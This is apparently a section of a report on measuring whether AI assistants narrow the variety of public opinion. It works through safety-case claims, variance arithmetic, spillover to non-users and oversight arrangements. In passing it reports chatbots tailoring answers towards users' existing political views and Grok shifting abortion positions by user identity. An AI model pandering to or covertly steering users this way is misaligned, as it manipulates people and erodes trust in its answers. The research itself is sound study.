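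A provider could test whether an assistant changes beliefs through evidence or through skill at persuasion. One version would argue to volunteers that the moon landings were real, and another would argue that NASA faked them. If both changed people's beliefs by the same amount, the assistant's skill would explain nearly all of the change. Researchers would fully debrief the volunteers afterwards.

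But much influence is neither reasoning nor manipulation. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 noticed the pattern. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversation between people. Unnoticed influence therefore can't be harmful in itself, or ordinary conversation would be harmful too.

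A person's friends use different words from one another, so their unnoticed influences may cancel out. A few companies' assistants talk to millions of people, and influence from one source doesn't cancel out in this way. A test of how change comes about should therefore also count how many people are moving in the same direction for the same reason.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how fast a system may shift someone's preferences and how far it may shift them in total. It acknowledges that the right comparison varies, and might be a human tutor for a teaching assistant. The limit on total change would stop a slow "boiling frog" shift that a speed limit alone would allow. But these limits would treat the Moon and tax shifts alike, because the two are equally large and fast. The limits are more useful as prompts to investigate than as definitions of harm.

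### What remains, and who pays

Whether a change can be reversed mainly determines how long a society can wait for better evidence before acting. Use of the word "delve" rose and then fell without regulation, but a town can't easily bring back a newspaper that has closed. If researchers need five years to detect a change that becomes permanent after three, society has to act on weaker evidence. Reversibility doesn't make a change good or bad, since some lasting changes are welcome, such as a rise in literacy, and even a temporary panic is unwelcome.

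The number of people who still disagree matters too. If 10 per cent still favour a higher tax rate, candidates can stand for it and newspapers can argue for it. If only one person in 1,000 does, the majority may never hear that it could be wrong. Near-unanimity about the Moon landings is much less worrying, because astronomers and archives preserve the evidence whatever the public believes. Remaining variety is also the only one of these criteria that clearly identifies the town's loss, because it applies to the whole set of proposals.

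A change can both help and harm the same people. Holzwarth and colleagues found that scientists in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used words typical of AI-generated text much less than native speakers before 2023, and almost as often by 2025. This is homogenization, but it probably helped many of them publish in a foreign language. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may now take such words as a sign of low skill. If so, the people whom AI helped most will also be harmed most by the backlash.

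Some harms have no obvious victim. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines an initial harm roughly as an event that would, by default, leave some party worse off or violate one of its rights. No resident of the town is clearly worse off for having a better-written proposal, so this definition covers the lost ideas only if the town itself counts as a party.

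The Moon case concerns a settled fact, so truth and the use of honest reasons are enough to show that the change is harmless. For open questions, it is more informative to look at how much variety of opinion remains and how many independent influences people have, because neither requires knowing the right answer. These criteria also allow for a real consensus, provided that people reached it by different routes and some dissenters remain.

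### Do earlier alarms show that people will adapt?

New media have alarmed people before, and society has usually carried on. Anderson and colleagues point out that the printing press standardized written language, which few people now regret. They add that there may be little cause for concern if AI is only speeding up changes that people would have chosen anyway. Past alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence before declaring an emergency.

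Past adaptation is weaker evidence that all will be well. People who learned standard spelling at school are poor judges of what it replaced, which is the shifting baselines problem that Pauly described. Adaptation also took work. Bernardi and colleagues note that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, so a danger may look exaggerated now because people took it seriously in time. AI assistants also differ from the printing press, which could serve any author, because a handful of companies decide how the main assistants answer.

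### Who should set the acceptable level?

Providers know their systems best, but they benefit from lenient limits and can drop them, as OpenAI did with its persuasion grades. A regulator could set limits for settled facts, such as voting dates, without much controversy, but on contested questions a government would be tempted to protect opinions that suited it.

A citizens' panel, a randomly selected group that hears evidence and discusses it, could judge whether a change is harmful without a commercial or political stake in the answer. Duinker and Greig's argument that public consultation is better suited to questions about social values than to questions about fish stocks supports using one. But whoever convenes the panel chooses its questions and witnesses, and its members will have grown used to AI assistants like everyone else. Showing them answers people gave before 2022 would at least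 let them see what had changed.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to have a panel choose which questions matter and how much variety should remain, and a regulator make providers measure and report their effects. Neither would tell people what to think. Li and colleagues argue that the standard for harm should be as open to scrutiny as the evidence, so the panel would have to publish its reasons and revisit them.

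No such panel exists for AI and opinion. Until one does, a provider can report the largest effect that its evidence doesn't rule out and let readers apply their own limits. If a trial shows that an assistant cuts support for a higher tax rate by between 1 and 4 points, the size of the effect is acceptable to anyone whose limit is at least 4 points. The provider doesn't have to claim that 4 is the right limit, but it should record the missing limit as an unanswered defeater.

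A conditional claim like this isn't enough for harms that could become permanent, since the newspaper might close while people were still debating how much loss to accept. For those harms, the provider would also need a trigger agreed in advance, such as a set fall in subscriptions.

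## What would a provider-level claim look like written out?

A provider that wanted to do more than report its evidence would have to commit to a limit, as in the claim below. The provider, country and numbers are all invented for illustration.

> Over twelve months, this provider's assistants do not reduce the variety of opinion in country C on ten listed contested questions by more than 10 per cent, compared with what it would have been without them.

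This is a contribution-bounding claim. If a citizens' panel chose the ten questions and the limit, and the provider measures variety as the variance of people's answers on a numerical scale, the claim rests on six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Can anyone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captures the variety that matters | Repeated surveys that also count positions and clusters | Yes, if people write their own answers |
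| The provider knows what the variance would have been without its assistants | A comparable country without them for a year | No, only approximations |
| Users, 30 per cent of the population, move at most 10 per cent of the way towards the average opinion | A randomized trial lasting a year | Yes, but existing trials are much shorter |
| Non-users move at most 2 per cent of the way | Trials that vary the share of users from town to town | In principle |
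| The other sub-claims hold for every new version | The same tests on each version | For the assistant's answers, but not for a year's effect on opinion |
| The provider would detect a breach and act on it | Large surveys, an agreed response and someone to enforce it | The surveys, yes, but nobody has the job of enforcing the limit |

### The arithmetic

Suppose opinions on one of the questions start with a variance of 1. Users move a tenth of the way towards the average, so each user's distance from it shrinks to 0.9 of what it was, and the variance among users falls to 0.9², or 0.81. If nobody else changes, the variance for the whole country is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.943, a fall of 5.7 per cent.

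Now suppose that non-users talk to users and move 2 per cent of the way as well. The variance among non-users falls to 0.98², or about 0.96, and the variance for the country falls to 0.915. The country's loss rises to about 8.5 per cent, but the gap between users and non-users shrinks from 19 per cent to 15.7, which makes the assistant look less influential. A provider that multiplied this gap by the share of users would report a loss of 4.7 per cent, little more than half the true figure. If non-users moved as far as users, the country would lose 19 per cent of its variance and the comparison would show no gap at all.

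At 8.5 per cent the claim holds, with 1.5 points to spare. It fails if users move 13 per cent of the way instead of 10, or if non-users move a little over 3 per cent instead of 2. The claim is most sensitive to movement among non-users, which is also the hardest quantity to measure. Each extra point of movement among non-users reduces the country's variance by about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.5 for users, because there are more non-users.

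It also depends on the number of users. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, which found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. If 13 per cent of people used the assistant, the loss would be 5.9 per cent, more than half of it from spillover. If 50 per cent used it, the loss would be 11.5 per cent, so the provider could break its promise just by gaining users.

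### Does variance capture variety?

A provider that relied on variance alone would miss some losses. *SimPol* (2026), a study of political beliefs in Europe, lists nine ways to measure how polarized opinions on one scale are, and treats them as complementary. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) points out that variance can fall while opinions cluster more tightly. In the earlier example of 700 people spread evenly over a seven-point scale, suppose everyone who chose 1, 2 or 3 moves to 2, and everyone who chose 5, 6 or 7 moves to 6. The variance falls by only 14 per cent, although the number of positions people hold drops from seven to three.

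The strongest defeater is that assistants may push people in different directions. *AI Pandering* used language models to play users with various political views and found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. If half the users in the example moved a tenth of the way towards the average and half moved a tenth further from it, the variance would rise by 0.3 per cent. The provider could truthfully report no loss of variance, although every user's opinion had moved. But Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports a *Financial Times* analysis in which every major chatbot nudged its users towards more moderate views, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and its main rivals towards the centre-left. Both patterns could occur, depending on the question and the user.

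Even in a large experiment, different measures can point in opposite directions. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, some of whom saw an AI answer above their search results. Those who saw it took in 69 per cent more information on the topics that most readers had in common, which looks like homogenization. But the effective number of topics across the audience rose from 44.4 to 46.4. The experiment measured what people read, not what they thought, but the provider should still name several measures in advance.

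The surveys must also record people's own views. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34 per cent of participants on one crowdsourcing platform had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and that the AI answers were more alike than human ones. A survey with many such answers would exaggerate the loss of variety. The paper finds that patterns across all of a respondent's answers can help reveal AI use. Face-to-face interviews would reduce this risk but cost more.

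### What would opinion have been without the assistants?

If the provider surveys the country in January and December, it can't assume its assistants caused the difference. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares people who took part in organized discussions with a control group who didn't. Among the controls, the variance of opinion rose on only one of 44 questions and fell by more than 10 per cent on six. On those six questions, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a breach of the provider's limit even though the controls took part in no organized discussions.

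Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023, was close to a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) measured its effect on software developers by comparing Italy with France or Portugal. The same design would work for measuring effects on opinion if each country had matching surveys. But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the ban reduced output only briefly, because Italians found ways around it. The ban was too short and too easy to bypass to show what a year without assistants would do.

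Spillovers can also expose some or all of a comparison group, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026). The alternative is to forecast opinion from past opinion, with the widening margin of error described earlier.

The strongest defeater concerns the word "absence". As with marginal-risk figures, users might switch to a rival if the provider's model were absent. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, found that models from six companies shifted people's views in very similar ways, so the provider's claim could be true even if the six had together greatly narrowed opinion. The claim should therefore specify a comparison in which users don't switch.

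### How far do users move?

Hewitt and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on users. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to a chatbot about either policy proposals or travel. The standard deviation of opinion on the proposals rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it started at about 3, the variance rose by about 7 per cent. In deliberative polls, where randomly chosen citizens discussed the same proposals with one another and with experts, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13.

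The rise was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel, so it may be noise. It gives the provider limited support, since the provider's claim rules out only a fall in variety. A critic worried about polarization would find it less reassuring.

These were single conversations of about ten minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained a month later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that the effects of one conversation did not last until the follow-up survey.

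A claim about twelve months depends on how repeated effects add up, and this is where the sub-claim is weakest. Suppose users have one political conversation a month, and each conversation moves them 6 per cent of their original distance towards the average. If 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives each month, the total settles at 6/(1 − 0.4), or 10 per cent, and the sub-claim holds. But if 60 per cent of each shift fades within a month and the rest never does, each earlier conversation leaves 2.4 points behind, and by the twelfth the total is 11 × 2.4 + 6, or about 32 per cent. With the same spillover as before, the country would then lose 19 per cent of its variance. A follow-up after one month would give the same result in both cases, but a year-long trial could distinguish them.

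### How far do non-users move?

To measure spillover, researchers can vary how many people in each community receive a treatment. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) does this with a health-education programme. Among people who had been trained themselves, the share of correct answers was about 2.7 points higher when 80 per cent of connected households were trained than when 30 per cent were. The paper suggests that untrained people may gain less from contact with trained households, partly because they lack the background knowledge to follow what they hear. Non-users may not have the same partial protection from opinions passed on by users, because people don't need training to adopt a friend's view on tax.

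When researchers can't assign assistants to people, they can compare non-users who have one or two friends who use an assistant with non-users whose friends don't. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) applies this method to another kind of adoption. After adjusting for existing differences between the groups, it found smaller spillovers than a simple regression had estimated.

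For AI itself, the mathematical model in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, described earlier, gives some indication. The whole network's average opinion moved toward the AI's bias even when only 60 per cent of the simulated users adopted the AI.

The strongest defeater is that there may be no true non-users left. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries on a search page shifted people's attitudes on publicly debated issues, with a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. Someone who has never opened an assistant may read such summaries every day. If the provider's model writes them, the provider should count those readers as users, which would raise the 30 per cent considerably.

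### Would the claim survive the next version?

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested two releases of xAI's Grok with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. On a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 10 the least, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones in February 2026. By July, Grok 4.3 no longer shifted toward liberal users' views and averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, depending on how hard they pressed for an answer. It still averaged 0.83 with strong conservatives.

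If refusals count as neutral, the overall average hardly moved, from 5.10 to 4.72. A provider checking only the average would have missed the change. Timoneda notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests of political bias use single questions and vary the slant of the question, not the identity of the user. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can test it further.

Changes also do not run steadily in one direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models treat paired requests from opposing political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that an earlier update moved OpenAI's main product towards neutrality.

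A provider could keep its old versions available and run scripted conversations like Timoneda's before each release. These tests are cheap, but they measure only the system's answers, not their effect on opinion. The strongest defeater is that by the end of a year-long trial of opinion, the provider would have long since replaced the version tested. A rule could require a new trial whenever the answers changed by more than a set amount, but the provider would have to know how changes in answers affect opinion to choose that amount. Buhl and colleagues said in 2024 that developers needed research on when and how to update a safety case after deployment.

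### Would anyone notice a breach, and act?

If opinions follow a bell curve, two surveys of about 3,000 people each could reliably detect a 10 per cent fall in variance on one question. Distinguishing a fall of 8.5 per cent, which the claim allows, from one just over 10 per cent would take more than 100,000 people per survey. Averaging the ten questions would reduce that number by at most a factor of ten. The provider would do better to set its trigger well below the limit, for instance at 5 per cent, and accept some false alarms.

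Acting on the alarm is harder. The strongest defeater is that people might keep their narrowed opinions after the provider withdrew the assistant, and some would find a way to keep using it, as in Italy. Regulators aren't expecting such an alarm either. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a gradual loss of variety isn't among the four systemic risks specified in the EU's code of practice.

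### How the claim weakens under pressure

Suppose a reviewer raises these defeaters one after another, and each time the provider retreats to a version it finds easier to defend.

1. The variety of opinion in country C will not fall by more than 10 per cent this year.
2. Our assistants will not reduce it by more than 10 per cent, compared with their absence.
3. The opinions of people who use our assistants will not be more than 20 per cent less varied than those of people who don't.
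4. Our assistants will describe at least four positions on each of the ten questions.
5. We will test our assistants for narrowing and review the results every quarter.

The provider drops the first version, an outcome-bounding claim, because wars, elections and rival companies also change opinion. It drops the second, the worked claim, because it can't observe the country without its assistants or put a firm limit on spillover. It could support the third with a trial, and the example satisfies it comfortably, with a gap of 15.7 per cent.

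The third version is the first that is not about society. It compares the opinions of users and non-users but doesn't cover the country as a whole. Worse, the claim becomes easier to meet as the provider's influence spreads, because the gap between the groups closes when non-users change too. The fourth version is about text, and the fifth, a process-adequacy claim, is about the company's staff.

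The provider would do better to keep the second version and claim that the assistants reduce variety by no more than 10 per cent if non-users move no more than 3 per cent of the way towards the average. With the other numbers unchanged, a 3 per cent move would give a loss of 9.8 per cent. This is still a claim about the country, and readers can see that the provider hasn't established how far non-users move.

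### The same claim for peer review

For an institution such as peer review, the measure is easier to defend, and the counterfactual is the first part of the claim to fail. The claim might be that a provider's assistants do not reduce the number of different problems three reviewers find in a paper by more than 10 per cent, compared with having no such assistants. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to extract and match the criticisms in ICLR reviews. The number of different problems per three reviews fell about 5 per cent, from 19.9 for the 2026 conference to 19.0 for 2027, while the overlap between two reviewers' criticisms rose from 12.0 to 21.3 per cent. The level of overlap depends on which model does the matching, but all four models that Gusev tried found a rise. Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused it, and overlap also rose between reviews that a detector had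 not flagged as AI-written. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomized trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, but it doesn't supply the counterfactual either. About 27 per cent of papers were accepted whether their reviewers could use AI for limited tasks or not at all. But 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using AI anyway, so the trial compared two rules, not a conference with AI and one without it. The sub-claim about users fails next. Like Abdulhai and colleagues, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores. However, a detector's flag doesn't show which company's model a reviewer used, so a conference could measure the whole change and still be unable to tell any one provider how much of it came from that provider's assistants.
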